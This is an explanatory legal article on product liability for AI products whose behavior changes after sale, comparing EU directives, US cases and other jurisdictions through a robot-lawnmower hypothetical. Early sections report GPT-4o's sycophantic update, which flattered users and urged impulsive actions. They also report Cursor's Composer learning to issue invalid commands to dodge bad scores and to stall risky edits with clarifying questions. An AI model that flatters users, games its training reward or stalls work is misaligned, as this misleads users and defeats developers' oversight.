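# Who Is Liable When an AI Product Changes Its Behavior After Sale

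## How AI products change after sale, and the basic rules of liability

Product liability is the law that makes those who supply a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Judges and legislators built it around cars, power tools, medicines and other goods that leave the factory finished and then only wear out. Products that contain artificial intelligence (AI) often change after sale. Makers replace their software over the internet, some products learn from their owners, and some depend on a model that runs on another company's computers. Other businesses retrain the products they buy. When such a product injures somebody, the version that caused the injury may differ from the one the buyer took home, and a court then has to decide who, if anyone, pays.

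The European Union is changing its law on this liability. Its older statute, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985, "the 1985 Directive"), ceases to be valid on 8 December 2026 but will still govern products supplied before 9 December 2026. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 ("the revised Directive") applies to products supplied from that date and expressly covers software. The United States has no single statute of this kind, and its rules vary by state.

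### Five ways the behavior can change

The most obvious way an AI product changes after sale is through an update from its maker. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. They changed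 the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A bad software update puts a fault into products people already own and are used to, whereas a car maker's bad design change affects only cars it has yet to build.

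A product can also change after sale without an update, by learning from data it encounters in use. The Nest, a thermostat that went on sale in October 2011, builds a heating schedule from its owner's adjustments. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed one. One man had turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, and the thermostat treated this as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Nine participants thought the device remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought the learning worked badly. These problems arose because the thermostat recorded temperature adjustments but not the reasons for them, and owners had no convenient way to mark an adjustment as an exception.

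Nest thermostats still learn from their users' adjustments. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* explains that the fourth-generation model adapts to adjustments through the day, while an older learning feature learns from every adjustment at first and later only from those repeated on more than one day. A wrong temperature rarely hurts anyone, but the same mechanism could cause injuries in a machine with blades.

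Some product changes fall between learning and updating. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding assistant, collects users' reactions to its Composer model, retrains the model on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two behaviors that the model picked up this way. The training process discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff chose neither behavior, but they built the training process, tested each version and released it, so for liability purposes this looks like an update from the maker.

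Some products hold only part of their own software and rely on a server for the rest, so a change on the server alters the product even though nothing in the buyer's hands has changed. The GPT-4o episode is also a documented instance of this, since the phones and laptops on which people used ChatGPT stayed the same. In that episode one company ran both the app and the model. The situation is harder when a product's maker rents the model from another company. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that providers increasingly serve robot models from the cloud and retire or replace them on their own schedules. The model that drives a robot can therefore change behind a stable name without anyone breaking a promise. The researchers knew of no documented robotics incident of this kind, so for physical products the risk is so far inferred from how the supply chain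 works.

A change can also come from an ordinary user or from a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, *Cursor* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on the same open-source checkpoint (a saved state of a trained model) as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Composer 2.5 does something harmful, the behavior may come from the original training, Cursor's further training, or the combination of the two.

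An AI product's behavior can change even if its model is never retrained, so a maker can't prove that the product behaves as it did at sale just by showing that the model file is identical. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested AI agents whose weights, the numbers set by training, stayed frozen while the researchers gave them extra instructions or a store of earlier feedback. With the instructions, the model Mistral Large went from failing all four runs of one task to passing all four, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from three passes to none on another. Four runs are few, and individual results like these could partly be luck. OpenAI also found that in some cases ChatGPT's stored memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates adaptation through memory or context from learning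 that alters the model itself, and recommends version control and repeat testing for the second kind.

Finally, a product may stay the same while the conditions around it change. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists seasonal variation, aging hardware, market shifts and new regulations among the changes that can make a fixed system perform worse. Industrial monitoring systems are a recurring example, since they degrade when manufacturing conditions drift, as *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes. A security flaw may also be harmless for years until somebody works out how to exploit it. The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, accepts that a maker could be liable for damage caused by its failure to supply security updates after sale, in a passage reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*.

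In products sold in 2026, updates from makers are routine. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of launching it. Remote models are common in chatbots and increasingly common in robots. The same chatbots now offer stored memory and accept instructions from users. Models that keep retraining themselves after sale are still the exception. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) says that "most of today's AI systems remain static after deployment," and Behdin and colleagues say the same of systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The exceptions they list include the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a system that kept learning how to match drivers with riders. These are researchers' descriptions of their field, not counts of products sold, and simpler kinds of learning reached homes long ago, as in the thermostats.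 Freezing a model doesn't remove the problem, because a model that never changes is the most exposed to changes in its surroundings, which is why makers send updates.

People who live or work with a product also learn what to expect from it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. The system has changed, but they still expect it to behave like the old version. The paper adds that two copies of what appears to be the same system can behave differently at two sites because local data or update schedules differ. A parent who has watched a neighbor's machine stop reliably for a year has good reason to trust it, but the machine's behavior may have changed since then.

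### Negligence, strict liability and defects

An injured person who sues usually wants damages, the money a court orders one party to pay to make up for another's loss. The main grounds for damages are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the court considers what the company tested, what it knew, and what a careful company would have done in its place. Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Under the leading American formulation, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, it applies even where the seller "has exercised all possible care".

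Even under strict liability, the 1985 Directive requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. US law is similar. The teaching site Open Casebook notes that products can injure people even when they work exactly as they should. For example, a knife maker is not liable just because a sharp knife cuts someone. The argument in a strict liability case is therefore about the product's behavior rather than the company's. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, counts this as an advantage in AI cases, because the practices of AI developers are often opaque to outsiders. An injured person may find it easier to show what a machine did than to reconstruct how its maker trained it. This advantage shrinks, though, if the machine no longer behaves as it did on the day of the accident.

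What counts as a defect differs between the two systems. The EU applies a single test, whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect. In the US, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into three categories. (The Institute is a private legal body, and its "restatements" summarize case law; they bind nobody until a court adopts them.)

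- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. One lawnmower leaves the factory with a loose blade guard, and the rest of the batch is fine.
- A design defect affects every unit. It exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe, as when a whole line of mowers lacks a sensor that it ought to have.
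- A warning defect lies in the instructions. The manual fails to mention that the mower can miss small objects, and a reasonable warning would have reduced the danger.

Only the definition of a manufacturing defect is fully strict. The definitions of design and warning defects refer to foreseeable risks and reasonable precautions, which brings them close to negligence. Not all states accept these definitions. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement, although it drew on some of its principles.

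### Why the law looks at the moment of supply

Both systems assessed products as of the moment they left the supplier. The American Law Institute's 1965 rule applied to a product that reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold", and the 1998 version requires the defect to have existed at the time of sale or distribution.

A Texas case in the CALI casebook shows why a defect must have existed when the product left the manufacturer. Tiburicio Ledesma bought a new Ford pickup in March 1999 and crashed it in June, after about 4,100 miles. The rear axle assembly had come apart. Ledesma argued that a defect had made it fail and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had broken the axle. The trial judge asked the jury whether a manufacturing defect existed when the truck left Ford's possession, and the jury found for Ledesma and awarded $215,380.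 In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that the truck must also have deviated from Ford's specifications. The court treated the defect's existence when the truck left Ford as a separate requirement, which keeps the manufacturer from paying for whatever happens to a truck on the road.

In the preamble to the 1985 Directive, EU legislators wrote that they wanted to apportion the risks of modern production fairly. Because products age, safety standards rise and science advances, they considered it unreasonable to hold a producer liable indefinitely. Several rules follow from this. A court takes into account when the product went into circulation, and a product does not become defective merely because a better one appears later. The maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after supply (the later-defect defense),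 or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time (the development-risk defense). Claims expire ten years after the maker put the actual item into circulation.

Traditional liability rules assume that a maker has little control over a truck or a toaster once it leaves the factory, while owners, mechanics and the weather can affect it a great deal. *Product liability considerations for AI enabled medtech* (2024), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the usual theories of defect in US law fit goods that stay unchanged, whereas AI products can change as consumers use them or as intermediate manufacturers modify them. A maker that can rewrite a product's software after sale still has control that a toaster maker loses. The revised Directive takes account of this through the idea of manufacturer's control, which can last well beyond the sale. But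 AI products also age, and a maker can fairly object to being liable indefinitely for a machine whose surroundings it never chose.

### The lawnmower and the neighbor's child

A hypothetical accident makes the rules easier to compare. A company first sells a robot lawnmower in the EU on 1 March 2027, so the revised Directive applies. The mower later injures a neighbor's child, causing a €300,000 loss. The four versions of this example differ only in how the mower became dangerous.

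| Case | What happens after the sale | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| A | An update on 10 May 2028 makes the mower stop less often | Update from the maker |
| B | The mower learns from its owner's overrides to ignore small still objects | Learning after sale |
| C | A flaw comes to light in 2029 and the maker sends no fix | Unchanged product, newly known danger |
| D | A garden-service company retrains the mower without the maker's consent | Change by a deployer |

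A court that considered only the mower's condition on 1 March 2027 would struggle with each case. In Case A, it would find that the mower stopped as often as it should, even though the maker later made it worse. Case B raises the same problem as the thermostat. The owner overrides the mower when it stops at a pine cone, and the mower records the override but not the reason for it. The mower could already learn this way on the day of sale, but it had not yet developed the dangerous habit.

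In Case C, the flaw may have been present from the start without anyone knowing, and the maker's lawyers will rely on that. The child's family will reply that the company knew by 2029 and did nothing. In Case D, the maker can say that a second business, the garden-service company, turned the mower into a different machine by retraining it. Much then depends on whether the retraining was a substantial modification, a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product.

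## Checking which law applies to the software

Before arguing about who changed the mower, the child's lawyer has to check that its software counts as a product, that it was supplied on a date the expected law covers, and that this law compensates this kind of harm. The claim can fail on any of these points. In the EU, the revised Directive covers most of them, while US judges have decided them case by case.

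### Software and information in the EU

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a product as any movable thing, and adds electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files, such as the design file that drives a 3D printer. The 1985 Directive mentioned movables and electricity but not software, so lawyers disagreed for decades about whether a program with no physical carrier was a movable at all. Recital 13, a paragraph of the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), removes most of the doubt. Software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as a subscription service, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. (Recitals guide judges in reading the articles but create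 no rules of their own.)

This matters for ChatGPT and Cursor's coding assistant, which have no physical part and might not have been covered by the 1985 Directive. It changes little for the mower, which was always a movable with software as one of its parts.

Under Recital 13, information is not a product, which excludes the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar distinction in 2021, in *VI v KRONE*. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that bad advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product.

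A chatbot that gives the same advice falls between the newspaper and the program. Its maker can call the answer information. The injured person can reply that nobody wrote the answer in advance, that running the program produced it, and that recital 13 mentions damage caused by the execution of software. This reply seems stronger when the complaint is about the program's behavior across many conversations, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, than when it is about one wrong fact. No court has yet ruled on this under the revised Directive.

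The revised Directive also excludes services as such, but it treats a "related service" as a component of the product. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's examples include live traffic data for a navigation system, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that controls other products. If the mower recognizes obstacles by sending pictures to a model on a remote server, the server's work counts as part of the mower, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control. Internet access is not a related service, but a mower that becomes dangerous whenever its connection drops could still be defective, because a manufacturer can design for lost connections.

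The revised Directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or takes users' personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. Publishing code on an open repository is not commercial supply by itself. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a product it sells, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not.

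This exemption may not cover every free or "open" AI model. Commercial supply can be free of charge, so a company that gives away a model to attract customers may well be outside the exemption. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional who builds software tools, reads it that way in *Neue Produkthaftung* for free tools on a company's website, but admits to being unsure. The preamble also describes open-source software as software whose source code people share openly and may freely use, change and redistribute. It is uncertain whether that description fits the many "open" models released as weights without the training code or data, sometimes under licenses that restrict their use.

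### The date of supply

The revised Directive applies to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". Placing on the market means the first supply of the product in the EU in the course of business. Putting into service covers products that a business starts using without anyone having sold them, such as a warehouse robot it builds for itself.

The original text gave the wrong date. It applied the revised Directive to products supplied after 9 December, while Article 21 kept the 1985 Directive for products supplied before 9 December, so neither covered a product first supplied on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December" and appeared in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026. Older guides still give the wrong date.

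For physical goods, the applicable law probably depends on when the individual item was placed on the market. The European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, known as the Blue Guide, applies "placing on the market" to each unit, not to the model line. Suppose the maker had started selling early, with one mower sold on 1 December 2026 and an identical one on 10 December, and both received the bad update of 10 May 2028. The first mower would fall under the 1985 Directive, so its maker could raise the later-defect defense. The second would fall under the revised Directive, which removes that defense when the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control. Whether the child's family recovers €300,000 under strict liability could therefore depend on which mower was involved.

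Cloud software is not sold in separate units, so the date that determines which law applies is open to dispute. A company that launched a chatbot in 2023 and has replaced its model many times since will say that it placed the product on the market in 2023, while a customer who subscribed in 2027 will say that the supply at issue in the claim took place that year. The German government's memorandum to its draft law, printed in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), supports the company's position. It states that updates and upgrades to software first supplied before 9 December 2026 do not bring the software under the new law unless they modify it so substantially that it becomes a new product.

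That exception raises the least settled question about dates, which is whether the old or the new law applies to a product sold before 9 December 2026 and substantially modified after it. A literal reading favors the old law. Placing on the market means the *first* supply, and the revised Directive defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already on the market or in service, so the modified mower has already had its first supply. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, and the modified product gets a new ten-year period for claims. It would be odd to make both of those changes and still apply the 1985 law.

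The second reading seems better for a change like the garden-service company's, and the German memorandum supports it. The answer is less clear for a large update from the original maker. The memorandum refers to section 5 of the draft, which covers only modifications made without the manufacturer's consent, so a maker that transforms its own 2025 mower with an update in 2028 would apparently stay under the old law in Germany. But another recital of the revised Directive supports applying the new law. If a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the recital treats the modified product as supplied or put into service at the time of the change. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and until then a claimant with an older product should plead both laws.

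The date of supply also determines when claims expire. Article 17 keeps the ten-year limit of the 1985 Directive but extends it to 25 years if the injury was latent and the victim could not sue in time. A victim who starts proceedings within the period keeps the claim. For a mower sold on 1 March 2027, the ten-year period ends on 1 March 2037, and an ordinary update does not restart it. A family injured by a bad update sent in January 2037 would have a few weeks to sue.

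### The harms covered in the EU

The revised Directive compensates people and not companies, and only for the types of damage that Article 6 lists.

| Type of damage | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm | Distress that no doctor would recognize as damage to health |
| Property | Private property and property in mixed private and business use | The defective product itself; property used only for business |
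| Data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for business, even in part; leaks and privacy breaches |
| Other losses | Lost income, medical bills and other material losses that follow from damage in the rows above | Pure financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy |

Some of these limits produce awkward results for AI products. A freelance designer whose AI agent deletes a folder of personal wedding photographs can claim the cost of recovering them, unless a backup can be restored for free. If the designer also used the folder for work, the claim fails. A laptop used for both purposes is covered, because the rule for property excludes only things used exclusively for work. According to the preamble, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

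Financial loss and discrimination are larger gaps, since many AI systems never touch anything physical. A recruitment program that starts rejecting older applicants after an update, or an investment app that starts recommending bad trades, has changed its behavior just as the mower did, but neither gives rise to a claim under the revised Directive. The victims keep whatever rights they have under contract, equality or data protection law. According to the Bundestag paper, victims in Germany can also sue for fault under the Civil Code, and such claims are likely to matter mainly for business property, violations of personality rights and pure financial loss.

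The list is still longer than the one in the 1985 Directive. Psychological harm and data are now separate entries, and the €500 threshold for property damage is gone. Each member state decides whether victims can also recover for pain and suffering.

### Which national laws are ready

A directive binds governments, and each member state has to write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 states published in late summer, lists three that had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its new act on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*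 (Nicolas, 2026) also reports that the act was adopted in October.

At least four states therefore had a law in place just before the deadline. The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament in the summer that were expected to pass in the autumn. Austria will probably be late. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but as of 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill.

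If a state transposes the revised Directive late, an injured person cannot rely on the Directive itself. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that it does not apply directly. The Court of Justice has long refused to let one private party enforce a directive against another, most clearly in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National judges must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. An Austrian judge could probably read "product" in the old Austrian act to include software, but could hardly ignore a clause that expressly grants the later-defect defense.

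A victim who loses for that reason may be able to recover from the state. Under the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, a government that fails to implement a directive on time must compensate people for the resulting loss if the directive was meant to give them identifiable rights. In practice, the victim would have to bring a second lawsuit after losing the first. A late law could also apply retroactively to products supplied since 9 December. The Austrian draft uses the Directive's date of supply, but it is not yet clear what parliament will do if it acts after the deadline.

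The court also has to decide which country's law applies. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, an injured person can usually rely on the law of the country where they live, if the product was on sale there. A German mower company that sells in Austria can therefore face Austrian law, whatever the German parliament has done.

National laws will differ even after all 27 member states have written the revised Directive into national law. The Directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but it leaves some choices open, and some governments have gone further than those choices allow. Freeman and colleagues note that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose gentler wording for the rule that helps claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving their case, and doubts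 whether the Directive permits this.

### How US courts came to treat some apps as products

American judges start from the definition of a product rather than from a date. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way, but services never do. This definition is easy to apply to software inside a machine. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the throttle-control software, and the car was plainly a product. The disputes concern standalone software, whose makers have argued in their defense that it is a service or speech.

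The argument from speech goes back to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after they consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and then picked and ate wild mushrooms. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because strict liability for them would discourage people from publishing. It distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts on the ground that pilots use charts as technical tools, like a compass. The court also remarked that software that fails to produce the result it was designed to produce might be another such tool. Lawyers have quoted this remark ever since, although it did not affect the outcome of the case.

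Courts were slow to follow this suggestion. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a program that New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing people before trial. A man released under that system had allegedly killed her son. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the program was not a product under New Jersey's statute because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially, and the court saw it as information and guidance for judges. The decision is not binding precedent and concerned a tool for public officials, so it is a weak guide to how courts would treat a chatbot sold to the public.

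The social media addiction cases changed the method for deciding whether software is a product. Families and school districts sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, claiming that the apps' design had harmed children. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal cases in California, examined the apps feature by feature and declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product. She asked whether each alleged defect resembled a defect in a physical object or concerned ideas and expression. She found that the alleged defects in parental controls, age checks, tools for limiting screen time and the steps for deleting an account resembled defects in physical objects. Some other claims failed because of Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for publishing what their users post.

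A state judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, had reached a different result a month earlier in parallel cases about the same apps. She dismissed the strict liability claims because the platforms were not products, but let negligence claims go forward. In March 2026, in the first of those cases to reach a verdict, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. So a plaintiff whose software is "not a product" may still win, but has to prove carelessness. Other courts have been less receptive. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a divided New York appeals court relied on Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech to throw out claims that social media algorithms had helped radicalize the man who carried out the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

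*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned whether a generative AI app counts as a product. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

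These decisions are encouraging for people injured by software, but they are weak precedent. Judges Gonzalez Rogers and Conway were both ruling on motions to dismiss, where the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Bills in Congress would settle the question. For now, the feature-by-feature method fits products that change after sale fairly well, since an update usually alters particular features. An update that removes an age check from a chatbot app looks like a change to a product. An update that makes the chatbot more flattering is harder to classify, because flattery consists of words, but in the GPT-4o episode it came from how the company had trained the model rather than from an idea someone wanted to express.

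In the US, as in Europe, product liability law centers on personal injury. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, which prevents a buyer from using product liability law to recover purely financial losses or the value of the defective product. The buyer has to rely on the contract for those losses. Some states also bar claims after a fixed period from the sale, generally 15 years in Texas, while others have no such limit.

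### The United Kingdom and other countries

The UK passed the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to implement the 1985 Directive and kept it after leaving the EU. The Act covers "goods" and electricity. That includes a mower with faulty software, but it is doubtful whether a downloaded app or a cloud service counts as goods. The maker can still raise the later-defect defense, so the child's family in Case A might have to prove negligence after the bad update.

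Reform is under way but not close to completion. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* describes the British regime as unchanged and reports that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, was consulting in 2026 on proposals that cover similar issues to the EU's reform. Northern Ireland is not in the EU but has to implement the revised Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The same app could then count as a product in Belfast while its status in London remains uncertain.

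Australia's national consumer law already defines goods to include computer software. Japan's Product Liability Act still covers only manufactured or processed movable property, so it covers the software inside a mower but not an app supplied on its own.

China and South Korea differ more on what a maker must do after the sale. Article 1206 of China's Civil Code requires producers and sellers who discover a defect in a product already in circulation to stop selling it, warn people or recall it. They are liable for any additional harm if they act too late or ineffectively. In South Korea, a manufacturer loses the development-risk defense if it knew or could have known of a defect after supplying the product and did not take suitable steps to prevent harm. In Case C, a Korean court could therefore hold the maker liable even if nobody could have found the flaw in 2027.

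## Deciding whether the maker still controlled the product: the EU rule

Once the child's lawyer has established that EU product liability law covers the mower, the maker's simplest defense is that the mower was safe when it was sold. That defense often succeeds under the 1985 Directive, but it fails under the revised Directive if the danger came from software, a digital service or a missing update that was still within the maker's control. The two sides will therefore argue about what control means and when it ends.

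### The later-defect defense in the 1985 Directive

Article 7(b) of the 1985 Directive contains the later-defect defense. The maker only has to show that the defect probably arose later.

This helps a maker that updates its products. The 1985 Directive still covers the early mower, which was sold on 1 December 2026. After the bad update, the maker runs the original and updated software side by side and shows that the original stopped in time. The family needs the same evidence to prove that the update caused the accident, so proving its case also proves the maker's defense.

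The family could reply that the update was a separate product, already defective when the maker sent it. That argument depends on whether software is a movable, which has long been disputed. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sees considerable merit in the view that it is.

In Case B the defense is weaker. The maker would argue that the mower did not behave dangerously when it was sold and learned to do so in the garden. The family would argue that the mower was defective from the start because it could learn dangerous behavior. The 1985 Directive does not mention learning, so a court could accept either argument. A court that only compared the mower's behavior on the day of sale with its behavior on the day of the accident would find for the maker.

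As Wagner notes, the 1985 Directive also left out any duty to monitor products in use, review complaints, warn owners or recall anything.

### What control means in the revised Directive

Wagner describes the principle behind the new rules as "liability follows control". The company that writes a self-driving car's software decides how the car behaves, as the driver does in an ordinary car. That company weighs the cost of each safety feature against its benefit, and Wagner thinks it will do so properly only if it bears the cost of accidents.

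Article 4(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Directive, defines manufacturer's control in two ways:

- **Control over a change.** The manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or it authorizes or consents to someone else doing so.
- **Continuing control of the product.** The manufacturer is able to supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through another company.

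The article lists these two conditions without an "and" or an "or" between them, but Recital 19 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) indicates that either is enough. A product already on the market remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send updates, even if it never sends any.

A manufacturer consents to a connection with another company's service if it presents that service as part of its own product. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer has to download from a third party's website. The television maker is liable, alongside the app's maker, for defects in the app, including defects that arise after the sale. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to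 prohibit it. A mower maker that publishes an interface for other companies' apps has therefore not consented to every app that uses it.

This largely settles whether a maker controls a model it rents. If a mower maker built its mower around a supplier's remote model and consented to the supply of that service, the service is within the maker's control. That remains true even if the supplier replaces the model overnight and the maker neither chose the new version nor knew about it.

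### The date for judging safety

Under Article 7(2)(e), a court assessing whether a product is defective considers when it was placed on the market or put into service. If the manufacturer kept control after that, the court considers when the product left the manufacturer's control. A mower whose maker switches off its update servers in 2034 leaves the maker's control that year.

If a mower injures a child while its maker can still update it, the mower has not yet left the maker's control, and the article does not cover this case. The sensible reading is that the court may consider the mower as it was on the day of the accident. Using any earlier date would bring back the rule that legislators set out to change.

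Scholars also disagree about how much of the product the later date covers. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, notes Wagner's view that it applies only to software, while hardware keeps the date of sale. The article refers to "the product" and makes no such division. Wagner's reading makes practical sense, because a maker can't replace a blade guard remotely. The division is less clear when software can make up for a hardware weakness, for example by slowing the blade when a guard starts to loosen.

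### The defense and its four exclusions

Article 11(1)(c) keeps the later-defect defense in almost the same words as before. Article 11(2) removes that defense if the defect is due to one of four causes and the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

| Cause of the defect | How it could arise in a mower |
|---|---|
| A related service | The remote model that recognizes obstacles starts to miss small children |
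| Software, including updates and upgrades | A new version raises the threshold for stopping |
| A lack of updates necessary to maintain safety | The maker leaves open a hole through which strangers can start the blades |
| A substantial modification | The maker's upgrade turns the mower into a machine that also clears snow |

The defense remains available for all other defects. If a mower's blade works loose after six years of use, the maker can argue that the defect arose after the sale, even if it sends the mower a software update every month.

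Even if the maker loses this defense, the family still has to prove its case, and the maker can still raise other defenses, including the development-risk defense. The exclusions also apply to other defendants. An importer that brought the mower into the EU loses the later-defect defense when the defect comes from the manufacturer's update, even though the importer could not have stopped the update.

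### Learning is missing from the list

Article 11(2) lists updates, upgrades and services but not learning. Under Recital 50, however, manufacturers are liable for later defects that result from software within their control, whether in the form of updates, upgrades "or machine-learning algorithms". Since a recital cannot create a rule, the family has to show that the article itself covers learning.

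The easiest way to cover learned behavior is to rely on the word "software". The article removes the defense for defects due to software, *including* updates, so updates are only one example. If a mower has learned to ignore small objects, learning has changed the values in its software, and a defect in those values is a defect due to software. This argument seems convincing when the article is read with recital 50.

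The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) takes a different approach. The Institute, an independent body that works on European law reform, argues that if an AI system becomes defective through later learning, the cause is typically its design, which was the manufacturer's responsibility. But the paper also describes systems that adapt after handover, when they are "no longer under the manufacturer's control". The two passages can be reconciled because, in the second, the Institute argues that a hazardous ability to learn may itself be the defect. If so, the defect existed on the day of sale, and the defense fails regardless of who had control later.

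Both arguments lead to the same result for a connected mower, but to different results for a mower that learns entirely on its own and cannot receive updates. Its maker may have no continuing control, and Article 11(2) might not apply. The family would then have to persuade the court that the design was defective from the start, so a careful lawyer would plead both arguments.

Izquierdo Grau puts more weight on control than on design. The article describes three ways learning can go wrong: outdated or inaccurate data, an algorithm that makes the wrong choice among several options, and a newly learned function that performs poorly. In each case, the maker or AI provider can intervene by correcting the data or improving the algorithm. Izquierdo Grau argues that this ability justifies liability, even when the product made the decision autonomously.

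Izquierdo Grau would also limit the rules on continuous learning to generative AI, which is hard to defend because Article 7(2)(c) covers "any ability to continue to learn". The Nest thermostat learned from its owners without generating anything, and many generative models do not keep learning after release.

### How long control lasts

The test is the maker's *ability* to supply updates, so control may last as long as the product stays connected. A maker that announces the end of support but keeps its update servers running still appears to have control, as does one that hasn't sent an update for three years.

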